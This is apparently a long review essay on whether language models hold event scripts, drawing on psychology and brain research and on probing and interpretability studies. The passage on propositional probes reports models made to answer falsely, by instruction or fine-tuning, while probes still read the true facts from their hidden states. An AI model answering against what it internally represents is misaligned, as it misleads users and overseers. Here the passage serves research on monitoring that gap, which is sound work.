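CLadder puts the causal rules in the prompt, and the model only has to apply them for one question, so even a flawless version of the study would not show whether models store the causes in everyday scripts. Anna's story doesn't state that ordering soup leads to being served it, so the model has to supply that link from its weights. If a story contradicted the default, for example by having the restaurant bring soup only to people who don't order, a model would need both the stored link and the ability to set it aside and follow the story's rule instead.

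### Tests that association would fail

One pattern of causal reasoning is useful here because word association predicts the opposite result. Suppose that waiters forget 10% of orders, that the kitchen independently runs out of soup for another 10%, and that nothing else stops soup from arriving. If Anna's soup doesn't come, the probability that the waiter forgot is

$$P(\text{forgot} \mid \text{no soup}) = \frac{0.10}{1 - 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.53$$

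If Anna then learns that the kitchen has run out, the probability that the waiter also forgot drops back to 0.10. Psychologists call this explaining away. A forgetful waiter and an empty kitchen are both associated with missing soup, so a system that relies on association should treat evidence of one as making the other more likely. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compares people's and models' inferences in small causal networks with this structure. The same questions would work for everyday scripts, and researchers could probe the hidden states for each explanation before and after the model reads that the kitchen has run out.

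*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) offers a useful design for interventions, although it studies relations between words, such as that between a category and its members. The researchers identified the internal features that mattered most to a probe for each relation, then added them to neutral inputs and, in a separate test, removed them. Both changes had strong effects only in Llama 3.1, and the effects in GPT-2 were minimal. Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect of changing the selected ones. However, the tests measured effects on the probe's output, so a study of events would need to measure what the model goes on to write.

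Anna's spoon would make a good test case because it has all three relations to other events. Her order causes the spoon to be brought, it usually arrives before the soup, and she needs it to eat. If researchers erase a model's record of Anna's order, the model should no longer predict that the spoon or the soup will arrive. If they erase only the record of the spoon, the model should still predict that the soup will arrive, and that Anna will ask for a spoon before she starts eating.

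## How people represent events, and where models differ

Psychologists have looked for scripts in what people list, what they misremember, where they divide a story into parts and, more recently, how their brain activity changes as a story unfolds. They can't erase someone's memory of Anna's order and see what that person expects next. But one of their experiments controls for word association better than existing tests of language models do, and researchers could adapt it for models.

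### Steps that people add and reorder

Bower and colleagues first checked that people share scripts. They asked 161 Stanford students to list about 20 actions that people generally do in one of five situations. The 33 students who described a restaurant visit mentioned 730 actions between them, and only four of those came from one person alone. The agreement depended partly on the instructions. When the researchers asked for a common, boring story about a lecture instead of a list, students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures.

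Another 30 students read ten stories based on scripts and marked where one part ended and the next began. In the restaurant story, 20 of them marked a boundary after the customer sat down and 13 after he ordered, but only one did so between his receiving the menu and reading it. When the researchers split the group in two, the halves' marks correlated at 0.94 or higher for every story. People therefore seem to divide a restaurant visit into a few scenes with smaller steps inside them, as Schank and Abelson had proposed.

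The memory experiment used short stories that left out many of a script's steps. Eighteen students read 18 stories each, some of them based on the same script, such as John's visit to a doctor and Bill's visit to a dentist. Twenty minutes later, they wrote down what they remembered, as close to word for word as they could. When they had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they recalled were steps that belonged to the script but not to the story. The share was 31% when they had read two such stories and 28% with three.

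The 19% is the better evidence for default steps, because students who had read only one story had no other text in the experiment from which to borrow a step. A student who had read about both visits might confuse the two, and recall that Bill checked in with a receptionist only because John did. But recall can't show whether people infer a step while reading or work it out later when they try to remember.

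People also recalled steps in their usual order even when the story had scrambled them, so their knowledge of the script partly overrode what they had read. But they remembered events that interfered with someone's goal better than they remembered the routine steps, so the script didn't simply replace the story.

A language model that still has the story in its context shouldn't be expected to make the same mistakes, because it can copy the text. A model that recalls a scrambled story perfectly may have a restaurant script but not need it for the task. Researchers would have to look for default steps in its hidden states or its predictions about what comes next, as Hong and colleagues did with cake decorations.

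### A network that learns events without scripts

People could make these mistakes without storing a script as a list of steps. In *A Model of Event Knowledge* (2019), the cognitive scientists Jeffrey Elman and Ken McRae trained a neural network on sequences of activities, without labels for the events they belonged to. The network learned which people, things, actions and settings occur together at a given moment, and which activities tend to follow.

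After training, the network could fill in parts of an event that its input left out and predict what would happen next. It also made memory errors like people's and handled new variations on familiar events. No part of it contained an explicit script. Unlike the room network described earlier, it had to learn the order of activities, because it had to predict the next one.

This makes it plausible that a language model could learn scripts from prediction alone. It isn't direct evidence that one does, because Elman and McRae supplied activities already broken down into participants, actions and settings. A language model has to extract these from sentences, and the earlier results on roles show that it may do so only in part.

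### Schemas in brain activity

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. These changes track the activity of nearby neurons. The pattern across the blocks in a region is somewhat like a model's hidden state, and researchers can compare the patterns from two stories as they would compare two hidden states.

*Representation of real-world event schemas during narrative perception* (Baldassano, Hasson and Norman, 2018) did this with 44 people and 16 three-minute stories. Half of the stories followed a restaurant script (entering, sitting down, ordering, eating) and half followed an airport script (entering, going through security, boarding, sitting down). Some were films and others were spoken.

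To measure how strongly a region represents a script, researchers compare each stage of a story with the same stage of other stories, using patterns from different people, and compute

$$\text{schema score} = \text{similarity to stories with the same script} - \text{similarity to stories with the other script}$$

Many regions had high scores, but a region could get a high score by responding only to the topic, since restaurant stories contain food and airport stories contain planes. The best evidence against this explanation is that the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, was sensitive to the order of the stages. It was the only such region among those that Baldassano and colleagues examined in detail.

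People in the same experiment later recalled the stories aloud in the scanner. *Schema representations in distinct brain networks support narrative memory* (Masís-Obando, Norman and colleagues, 2022) compared participants' brain activity with the number of details they remembered. The more strongly the front of the medial prefrontal cortex represented the script during a story, the more details people later recalled from it. During recall, this region showed no reliable script pattern, while several areas further back did. Script activity was linked to better memory in mostly different regions during the stories and during recall.

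These results are correlations, so they are more like evidence from probing a model than from intervening on it. If the brain activity that matters when someone takes in a story is in a different place from the activity that matters when they recall it, a probe at one point in a model's processing could likewise miss a script that the model uses at another point.

#### Weddings with the same rituals in a different order

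The problem of topic disappears if two schemas have exactly the same content. Collin, Kempner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory*, achieved this with animated weddings from two invented cultures, North and South. After the opening, each wedding followed one of four paths:

| Culture | First ritual | Second ritual | Third ritual |
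|---|---|---|---|
| North | Campfire | Coin | Egg |
| North | Flower | Torch | Painting |
| South | Campfire | Torch | Egg |
| South | Flower | Coin | Painting |

Every ritual appears in half of the weddings in each culture, so a coin alone gives no clue to the culture. Viewers can't predict the first ritual. They need to know the culture only to predict the second, which depends on both the culture and the first ritual. The third depends only on the first, since an egg always follows a campfire and a painting always follows a flower.

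Forty people watched 24 weddings on the first day, 12 from one culture and then 12 from the other. They had to work out the rules for themselves, and most did. On the second day, they watched 12 new weddings from both cultures in the scanner, and then described each wedding from memory. Collin and colleagues looked for four kinds of pattern in their brain activity:

| What the pattern tracked | Where it appeared most clearly |
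|---|---|
| The culture | The hippocampus and many other regions |
| The particular path | The postcentral gyrus, a strip near the top of the brain |
| The current ritual | Visual areas at the back of the brain |
| The ritual before it | Part of the same visual areas, and some frontal regions |

In the regions that tracked the culture, activity was more similar between two North weddings than between a North wedding and a South wedding, even when the rituals compared were different. The same regions showed no reliable difference between the two paths within a culture. People remembered more details of a wedding when its culture pattern was stronger, but none of the other three patterns predicted memory.

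The pattern for the previous ritual was inverted, so the features most active during a campfire were the least active just after it. This inversion may keep people from confusing past events with current ones. If language models do something similar, a probe trained on sentences in which Anna is eating would fail to detect that she has eaten, or even give the opposite answer.

The culture pattern may represent only the label "North" or "South" rather than a schema, because each video gave the couple's culture at the start and viewers had to keep it in mind. The viewers' correct predictions show that they had learned the rules, but not that this pattern contains them. A test on language models would need to separate the label from the rules.

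### Where one event ends and another begins

Event segmentation theory tries to explain why people experience a continuous stream of activity as separate events. As Scotts, Möller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Organisation of event files*, people keep a temporary picture of the current situation, called a working event model, and use it to predict what will happen next. They continually compare these predictions with what they see or read. When the predictions become bad enough, they update or replace the model and experience an event boundary.

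Suppose a reader learns that Anna has ordered at a restaurant. The reader's event model predicts a waiter and a bowl of soup. If the next sentence is "The following morning, Anna missed her train", these predictions are useless, and the reader has to build a new model that includes a station. The restaurant script would have supplied the old predictions, and a script for train journeys can supply the new ones.

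Boundaries also affect memory. Scotts and colleagues describe earlier work in which people had more trouble retrieving information from before a boundary. They were worse at remembering sentences separated by "after a while" than by "immediately after", although no more time had actually passed. So people lose some access to the old event because the story has moved to a new one, not just because time has passed.

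It is harder to show that failed predictions cause event boundaries. *How the brain segments experience* (2026) measured the N400, a brain response that grows when a word is hard to predict or to fit into its context. It was larger when a character's goal changed unexpectedly, such as from borrowing books to shopping. The theory predicts this, but the N400 also grows after odd words in single sentences, where no event has ended. The result could also mean that readers start a new mental structure whenever new information is irrelevant to the current one.

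#### Moving a boundary without changing the story

If predictions come from a script, attending to a different script should move the event boundaries, even in the same story. In *Top-down attention shifts behavioral and neural event boundaries in narratives* (2023), De Soares, Kim and colleagues wrote 16 stories that each combined a script for a place with a script for a social situation, such as a marriage proposal in a restaurant. Each script had four stages, and the two scripts changed stages at different sentences.

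In an online study, 308 people each marked the boundaries in one story. Before the story began, some of them took on a role suited to one of the scripts. For example, a restaurant critic would get four questions to answer about the restaurant visit, and a wedding planner would get four about the proposal. People with a place role put their boundaries closer to the changes of stage in the place script than people with a social role did. The social roles improved memory for social details but had no detectable effect on boundaries.

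De Soares and colleagues found a matching shift in brain activity. They used a statistical method that divides a recording into stable periods separated by rapid changes. When people had a place role, these changes in the medial prefrontal cortex moved away from the social boundaries and towards the place boundaries. The story was the same, so at least some boundaries come from what people bring to a story.

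The difference between the two kinds of role remains unexplained. Entering a checkout line is a clearer change than realising that a couple is about to break up, so people may agree more easily on place boundaries. Or they may follow the social side of a story whatever their role, in which case the instructions would have little effect.

### Event boundaries from language models

In the first well-known comparison with a language model, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to copy out three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its boundaries with a consensus, made up of the points at which listeners' button presses peaked:

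| Story | Human consensus | GPT-3, asked for events | GPT-3, asked for long events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieman | 19 | 23 | 14 |
| Monkey in the Middle | 43 | 88 | 59 |
| Tunnel Under the World | 30 | 139 | 76 |

GPT-3 usually divided the stories too finely, but its boundaries matched the consensus better than chance in nearly every comparison. Michelmann and colleagues also report that its boundaries were closer to the consensus than a typical listener's. They measured the share of sentence endings at which two sets of boundaries disagreed. For the first hearing of Pieman, disagreement with the consensus averaged 0.261 for GPT-3 and 0.281 for individual listeners.

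That comparison favors GPT-3, because the measure gives better scores to those who mark few boundaries. The published figures are consistent with a total of 94 sentence endings in Pieman. Someone who marked no boundaries would disagree with the consensus only at its 19 boundaries and would score $19/94 \approx 0.20$, better than both GPT-3 and the average listener. Some listeners marked as many as 86 boundaries, which guaranteed a bad score.

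The number of matching boundaries, $m$, is more informative. GPT-3's main attempt at Pieman disagreed with the consensus at 0.255 of the sentence endings, so

$$\frac{19 + 23 - 2m}{94} = 0.255 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 9$$

GPT-3 found 9 of the 19 consensus boundaries. Placing 23 marks at random would have matched about 5, so the agreement is real but fairly weak.

GPT-4, a newer model, did better. In *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) gave three stories from Trevor Noah's memoir to 20 readers and ran GPT-4 and Llama 3 on the same texts, 20 times each. With little randomness in its output, GPT-4 marked about as many event boundaries as people did. Individual readers' boundaries correlated better with GPT-4's average than with the average of the other readers. Llama 3 marked too many boundaries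 and didn't match readers as closely.

Panela and colleagues also report that a group of readers shared more of its boundaries with a group of GPT-4 runs than with another group of readers. This is partly a result of their method, which counted a boundary if even one member of a group had marked it, then divided the number of shared boundaries by the total for the group with fewer. Nearly identical GPT-4 runs produce a short list of obvious boundaries, and at least one reader will have marked most of them. Ten readers produce a long list that includes many personal choices, so two groups of readers share a smaller fraction of their boundaries. The correlations don't have this problem.

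Both studies examined only the models' outputs. Starting a new line is also how writers begin a paragraph, so a model that has learned where paragraphs usually break could do well without representing events. The models also had the text on both sides of a boundary, as the readers of the memoir did, whereas most of the people compared with GPT-3 had to press a button as they listened. Today's best models would probably agree with people at least as well as GPT-4 did, but we still wouldn't know how they do it.

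#### Surprise as a sign of a boundary

Event segmentation theory suggests a test that needs no instruction to find events. If people experience boundaries when predictions fail, a language model's predictions should also change most at those points. There are two ways to measure this, where $w_t$ is the current word and $P_t$ is the model's prediction for the next word after reading it:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log P_{t-1}(w_t) \qquad \text{Bayesian surprise} = D_{KL}(P_t \parallel P_{t-1})$$

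Bayesian surprise is high when the current word changes the model's predictions about what comes next. The name of a rare soup on Anna's menu would have high surprisal but low Bayesian surprise, because it doesn't change the situation.

*Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2022), by Manoj Kumar and colleagues, used GPT-2 to compute surprisal and Bayesian surprise for stories that people had divided into events. Bayesian surprise rose at the event boundaries, but surprisal did not. This supports the theory and suggests that even an old model's expectations change at roughly the points where people experience a new event. However, Bayesian surprise compares predictions for neighbouring words, so grammar and changes of topic also affect it.

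#### Whether hidden states shift at boundaries

A large change in a model's predictions must involve some change in its final hidden state, but the theory also requires a working event model to stay fairly stable during an event and change quickly at the end. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes* (2026) describes this pattern in human brain activity, but comparable evidence about language models' hidden states is hard to find. Researchers who found it would still have to rule out vocabulary as the cause, because a new scene usually brings new words.

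The stories of De Soares and colleagues would suit this well because they contain two sets of boundaries. Researchers could precede the same story with an instruction to read as a restaurant critic or as a wedding planner, and apply the same statistical method to the model's hidden states. If the states change at different sentences under the two instructions, the story's wording can't be the reason. The instruction will affect the states throughout, so only the timing of the changes would count as evidence.

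### Remembering the order of a novel

Research on memory for order has examined models' internals more closely. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days. Participants saw pairs of 50-word passages from the novel and decided which came first. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered the same questions with the whole novel in their context.

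People and models both did better when the passages were further apart. People were close to chance on nearby passages, and both models reached at least 70% on distant ones. The similarity is less impressive than it looks, because almost any imprecise sense of position would produce it. Suppose that a reader's estimate of where each passage occurred has a typical error of $\sigma$ words. For passages $\Delta$ words apart, the chance of getting the order right is

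$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 53% if the distance is a tenth of the typical error and 76% if the two are equal, whether the estimate comes from the plot or from a count of pages.

To test whether the models relied on the plot, Pink and colleagues destroyed it by cutting the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffling them. The models' accuracy did not change reliably, so they didn't need to know how a murder investigation usually unfolds. There are no human results for the shuffled version.

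Pink and colleagues then found a single attention head in each model that supplied most of the information about order. When a passage from the novel is repeated in the question, this head attends to the original passage and retrieves its position, which the model stores along one direction. They identified this direction using a long list of random nouns, and it also tracked order in a transcript from the British parliament. Removing the direction from the head's output cut accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance. In the smaller model, strengthening it by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%, and no other head was necessary for high accuracy.

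This is much stronger evidence than a behavioural match, but it concerns the order of the text. If a story opens with Anna leaving a tip and then goes back to her soup, the head should place the tip first. That answers the question Pink and colleagues asked, but it gets the order of events wrong. Bower's readers tended to do the opposite, restoring the usual order when the text had scrambled it. Reading the stage of a script from a model's hidden states therefore requires first removing or controlling for this position signal.

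### How people and models compare

| Ability | People | Language models | Evidence about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracting from content | Brain patterns distinguish cultures that share all their rituals | No equivalent test for scripts | None |
| Inferring default steps | They recall steps that a story left out | Older models found an unprepared step about as surprising as a contradicted one | Outputs only |
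| Finding boundaries | They largely agree, and move boundaries when they attend to another script | GPT-4 agrees well with readers | Outputs only |
| Updating | They replace or revise an event model at a boundary | They often look back to the relevant words when a question comes | Probes and interventions |
| Remembering order | They tend to restore a script's usual order | They can retrieve a passage's position in the text | Probes and interventions |

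People and models agree best on event boundaries, but the evidence there covers only outputs. Researchers have looked inside models to study updating and order, and the methods they found look different from those that psychologists attribute to people. Much of the difference probably comes from access to the text, as with following objects. A script helps readers carry forward a short summary of the story, and a model that can look back at the text needs that summary less.

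Models may still have scripts, because looking back at the text can't supply the steps that a story leaves out. Evidence is missing for the first row, abstraction, and the invented weddings could provide it.

### A balanced test for language models

The weddings are useful here because researchers can't identify the culture by counting rituals. Only a combination, such as a campfire followed by a coin, identifies a northern wedding. Researchers should still rename the rituals, since newer models may have been trained on the original study.

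They should also use four regions in place of two cultures, so that the name of a place is no longer the same thing as its rule:

| Regions | After a campfire | After a flower |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Coast | Coin | Torch |
| Forest and Lake | Torch | Coin |

Researchers would train an open model further on several thousand varied wedding stories, none of which states the rule or compares regions. Putting the examples in a prompt would be easier, but the model could then find an earlier wedding with the same region and first ritual and copy what came next. The training should mix the regions. People learn these rules much better one region at a time, but a network trained that way tends to lose what it learned first.

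Each test story would introduce a new couple and their region, describe the first ritual, and add a neutral sentence such as "The guests waited for a moment." At that point the model has everything it needs to predict the second ritual. Let $D$ be the log-odds of a coin over a torch. The model has learned the rule if the following quantity is clearly positive:

$$I = \left(D_{\text{Hill, campfire}} - D_{\text{Forest, campfire}}\right) - \left(D_{\text{Hill, flower}} - D_{\text{Forest, flower}}\right)$$

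If the model only associated coins with Hill, both brackets would be equally positive and $I$ would be zero. Under the real rule, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative.

A high $I$ would still be behavioural evidence. To look inside, researchers would train a probe on the hidden states at the neutral sentence, using only weddings from Hill and Forest that began with a campfire. They would then test it on Coast and Lake, first with a campfire and then with a flower. The different possibilities give different results:

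| What the hidden states contain | Coast and Lake, campfire | Coast and Lake, flower |
|---|---|---|
| The rule shared by two regions | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |
| Only the ritual that comes next | Well above 50% | Well below 50% |
| A separate code for each sequence | Well above 50% | About 50% |
| Only the name of the region | About 50% | About 50% |

The second row falls below chance because the next ritual is reversed. A probe that had learned to detect an upcoming coin would put Lake weddings in the Hill group whenever they began with a flower. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different pairings of regions, since two names might resemble each other by chance. A text-only baseline that hadn't seen the training stories should score about 50% in both columns.

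Only the result in the first row would be evidence for a schema more general than particular sequences. The result in the third row would mean that the model had learned the four paths separately, which is closer to memorising four scripts than to having one schema with branches. A model that predicts every wedding correctly could still produce the result in the last row, if it combines the region's name with the first ritual only when it makes a prediction. Such a model would have the rules in its weights but wouldn't keep a record of which one applies.

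If the probe passes, the next step is to change the hidden states from the Hill rule to the Forest rule. The same change should make a torch more likely after a campfire and a coin more likely after a flower. A direction that simply made the model more likely to write about torches could produce only the first effect. The couple's names should stay the same, and the model should still answer Hill when asked where they come from. If nothing changes, the researchers should also edit the states between the region's name and the neutral sentence, in case the model is using one of those instead.

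Success would show that a model can form a schema from stories, but not that it already has one for restaurants. Researchers could test a similar contrast from everyday life without training the model further. Customers order, eat and pay at both table-service restaurants and burger counters, but they usually pay last at the restaurants and before eating at the counters. Cinemas also take payment first, while hairdressers usually take it last. Researchers could train a probe to separate the two kinds of restaurant just after the customer has chosen, then test whether it groups cinemas with burger counters and hairdressers with table service.

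## Checking a model's world model through its event knowledge

In a restaurant, people nearly always eat what the waiter brings, so "the waiter brought Anna's soup" is a good reason to infer that she ate it. The same inference is dangerous on a hospital ward, where a patient may leave the tablets a nurse brings on the tray, spit them out or fall asleep before taking them. A language model that made this inference when summarising nurses' notes would record some doses as taken when they were not.

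An audit could look for such mistakes inside the model, which would mean checking part of its world model, an internal structure that represents states of the world and the rules for how they change. Scripts would supply many of those rules, such as what normally happens after a nurse hands over a tablet.

### The audit question

An audit of event knowledge asks whether a model has a wrong or missing expectation about some class of events, and whether inspection can reveal this before the model's behaviour does. Let $\phi(s)$ be the state of affairs that a reference script gives at the end of story $s$, and let $\hat{\phi}(s)$ be the state that researchers read from the model. For a class of stories $C$, such as those in which a nurse leaves tablets at the bedside, the error rate is

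$$E(C) = P\big(\hat{\phi}(s) \neq \phi(s) \mid s \in C\big)$$

The choice of class matters because a model can have high average accuracy on a broad class of stories and still fail on every story in a narrower one. If bedside stories make up 1% of medication stories, a model could be right about 99% of medication stories and wrong about every bedside one.

If the model represents tablets as taken whenever a nurse leaves them behind, its expectation is wrong. If its hidden states don't distinguish doses that patients took from doses they didn't, the expectation is missing. A missing expectation is harder to establish, because a probe applied to the wrong part of the model would also find no distinction.

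"Before behaviour does" is also ambiguous. Inspection might warn of a mistake in the answer the model is about to give, or it might reveal a type of mistake nobody has yet seen the model make. The second would be more useful but is much harder.

### Auditing the medication script

The audit starts with a reference script, which should state what each step requires and what it changes. This is a simplified version for giving tablets:

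| Step | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse checks the patient, drug, dose and time | A current prescription | The nurse may give the drug |
| The nurse hands over the tablets | Checks that match the prescription | The patient has the tablets |
| The patient swallows them | The patient has the tablets and agrees to take them | The patient has had the dose |
| The nurse signs the chart | The nurse saw the patient take the dose | The chart shows the dose as given |

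Jin and Rinard formally treat text as the product of a causal model with hidden variables, and ask whether a language model has learned to represent those variables. In a story about giving a patient a dose, the main hidden variable is whether the patient has had it, which the story may never state.

Researchers would then test the model's outputs with matched stories, such as "The patient swallowed the tablets before the nurse left" and "The nurse left before the patient swallowed the tablets". Both use the same words, but only in the first could the nurse have seen the patient take the dose, and so sign the chart. They should vary the drugs, names and wording, and ask the question in several forms.

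The next step is to train a probe for "the patient has had the dose" on the hidden states at a neutral sentence, such as "The ward was quiet." The probe should work on wordings and drugs absent from its training stories, and it should beat shuffled labels and a strong text-only baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) has a good design for this comparison. Its probe uses a model's hidden state at the end of a physics question, before the model answers, to predict whether the model is sensitive to a misleading shortcut. The study averages the state over four versions of each question and compares the probe with eight predictors that use no hidden states. Researchers could also use modal difference vectors to check whether the model treats an untouched tablet as unlikely or nearly impossible.

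The researchers then copy the hidden state from a story in which the patient took the tablets into one in which he didn't, and let the model continue the second story. In the continuation, the nurse should sign the chart and nobody should offer the dose again, while the patient's name and the drug should stay the same. A random change of equal size to the hidden state should not have these effects. A failure to change the text would be inconclusive, since steering towards social events worked in OLMo but not in Gemma.

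Finally, the researchers write down what other mistakes the mechanism should cause before testing for them. Suppose a model has a tag for removed objects like the one in CodeLlama. If two patients take the same drug and the nurse withholds it from one, the model might leave the drug out of the other patient's summary too. Predicting this error and then finding it would be much stronger evidence for the mechanism than explaining an error somebody had already reported.

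The probe and the answer may disagree along the way. Ding and Zhang sort such results by whether the internal signal and the spoken answer are correct, which gives four cases for the ward:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | The model may have the expectation and use it | The hidden states contain information that the answer doesn't reflect |
| Probe wrong or at chance | The model may use a shortcut, or the probe may be in the wrong place | The expectation may be wrong or missing |

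An auditor who looked only at answers could not tell the two cells in each column apart. Ding and Zhang note that other researchers have found a gap between hidden states and answers in clinical triage, so this is a realistic worry for a hospital.

Nobody seems to have run the whole procedure on an everyday script. But researchers have tested several of the tools it would need, and the results show where it is likely to fail.

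### Reading out stated facts

An early tool of this kind, the propositional probe, turns hidden states into short logical statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built it for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It works in two stages:

1. Simple probes read each token for a name, a country, an occupation or a food, or report that it contains none of them.
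2. A measure of similarity matches each country, occupation and food to a name.

The second stage solves the binding problem, which here means working out who has which job. To build the measure, the researchers erased the information that linked names to attributes, then calculated which small changes to the hidden states would restore it. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture that information. Swapping two people's states within those dimensions swapped their attributes in the model's answers.

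Each test text gave six facts about two people. Feng and colleagues scored the extracted facts $A$ against the true facts $B$ with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the probe swapped the two people's occupations but got everything else right, four facts would match out of eight different ones in total, and $J$ would be 0.5. The researchers trained the probes only on simple English templates, and compared them with asking the model directly:

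| Test | Asking, $J$ | Probes, $J$ | Asking, all six right | Probes, all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |
| Short stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

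In the last two rows, the model's answers became much less accurate, but the probes still recovered most of the facts. So a model can represent what a text states and still answer incorrectly, and a probe can sometimes detect this.

But all of these facts were in the text. Another model could have extracted them by reading the stories, and the study doesn't include that baseline. The probes show what this particular model registered, which an audit needs, but the study doesn't show that they can recover a fact that is missing from the text and would have to come from a script. The probes were also used only on facts that don't change, and Feng and colleagues list changes of state as an unsolved problem.

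A ward would cause other problems for the method too. In a text about three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. And when the researchers tested whether the model linked occupations to the stereotypical gender, the probes showed less bias than the model's answers but were still biased. In that test, the internal record itself was partly wrong. An audit should find this sort of expectation, but someone who assumed the probes reflected the text accurately would miss it.

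### Testing whether the implied world is coherent

A probe can read a state almost perfectly from a model that handles the state incoherently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, demonstrated this by training models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They compared two familiar tests with two new ones that need only the model's outputs:

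- Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations.
- Two routes that lead to different situations should allow different continuations.

The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations, true differences found |
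|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two models' low scores in the last column may partly reflect a learned preference for direct routes, because a legal but roundabout turn is improbable in a collection of shortest paths. That preference doesn't explain why the models treated two routes to the same place so differently. The incoherence also made the shortest-path model worse at handling detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, its share fell to 6%, while the random-walk model still completed every trip.

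Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. This shows that a model can perform a task perfectly while representing the underlying situation inconsistently, though GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do better.

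These tests suit scripts well. A nurse can check the patient's identity and then the prescription, or the other way round, and the same steps should remain. If a model skips a later check after one order but not the other, it has failed to recognise that both lead to the same situation. Stories are harder to compare than routes on a street map, because a model can reasonably continue two stories differently for reasons of style. Researchers should therefore compare only the parts that depend on the state, such as whether the patient may now have the tablets. They would also need a script with definite states and rules, which procedures on real wards only approximate.

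#### What a model assumes when it learns a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead trained a model further on a small amount of new data and looked at how it generalised. If it has learned a world model, it should treat two inputs alike when they correspond to the same state, even on a new task.

They first trained a small model to predict planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The model's predictions did not follow this law. In one sample of solar systems, the formula that best described them was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance,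 and each of the five samples gave a different formula. A predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

A model trained on moves from the board game Othello was no better than an untrained one at treating different move sequences alike when they led to the same board. The trained model scored 0.70 and the untrained one 0.71, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The trained model tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained it to reconstruct the board, the boards it got partly wrong often still had the same legal moves as the real ones.

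This suggests a risk for the ward. Notes often continue the same way whether or not a dose was taken. For example, "The nurse moved on to the next bed" may follow both "The patient took the tablets" and "The patient left the tablets on the tray". If a model merges states that have similar continuations, it could lose the distinction between the two events. However, training text also includes accounts of missed doses and their consequences, which are easier to predict if the model keeps the distinction. The risk is therefore a hypothesis for an audit to test rather than a prediction.

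To test it, researchers could train copies of a model on a few stories with an arbitrary label, say "blue" if the patient has had the dose and "green" if not. They would then check whether the copies still label stories by the patient's state when the wording is quite different. Vafa and colleagues point out that this avoids a weakness of ordinary probes, which can decode several descriptions of a state without showing which one the model uses. But the test measures what a model learns easily, so it could miss a usable record of the dose that the model doesn't learn to use in the further training.

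### Putting hidden states into words

Probes find only what researchers have thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder has no such list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a word and writes a short description $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the average error:

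$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The resulting descriptions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states of three of Anthropic's Claude models. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary text summaries and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far.

The method helped researchers diagnose a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very slight cues that the user's first language was Russian, and they mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to search for, and find, training examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not. An auditor might trace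 a wrong script to faulty training data in the same way. But the researchers had already seen the model answer in Russian, so inspection explained the failure only after it had appeared.

#### False details in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions contain many false statements about the text and are more reliable about themes than details. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at several tokens.

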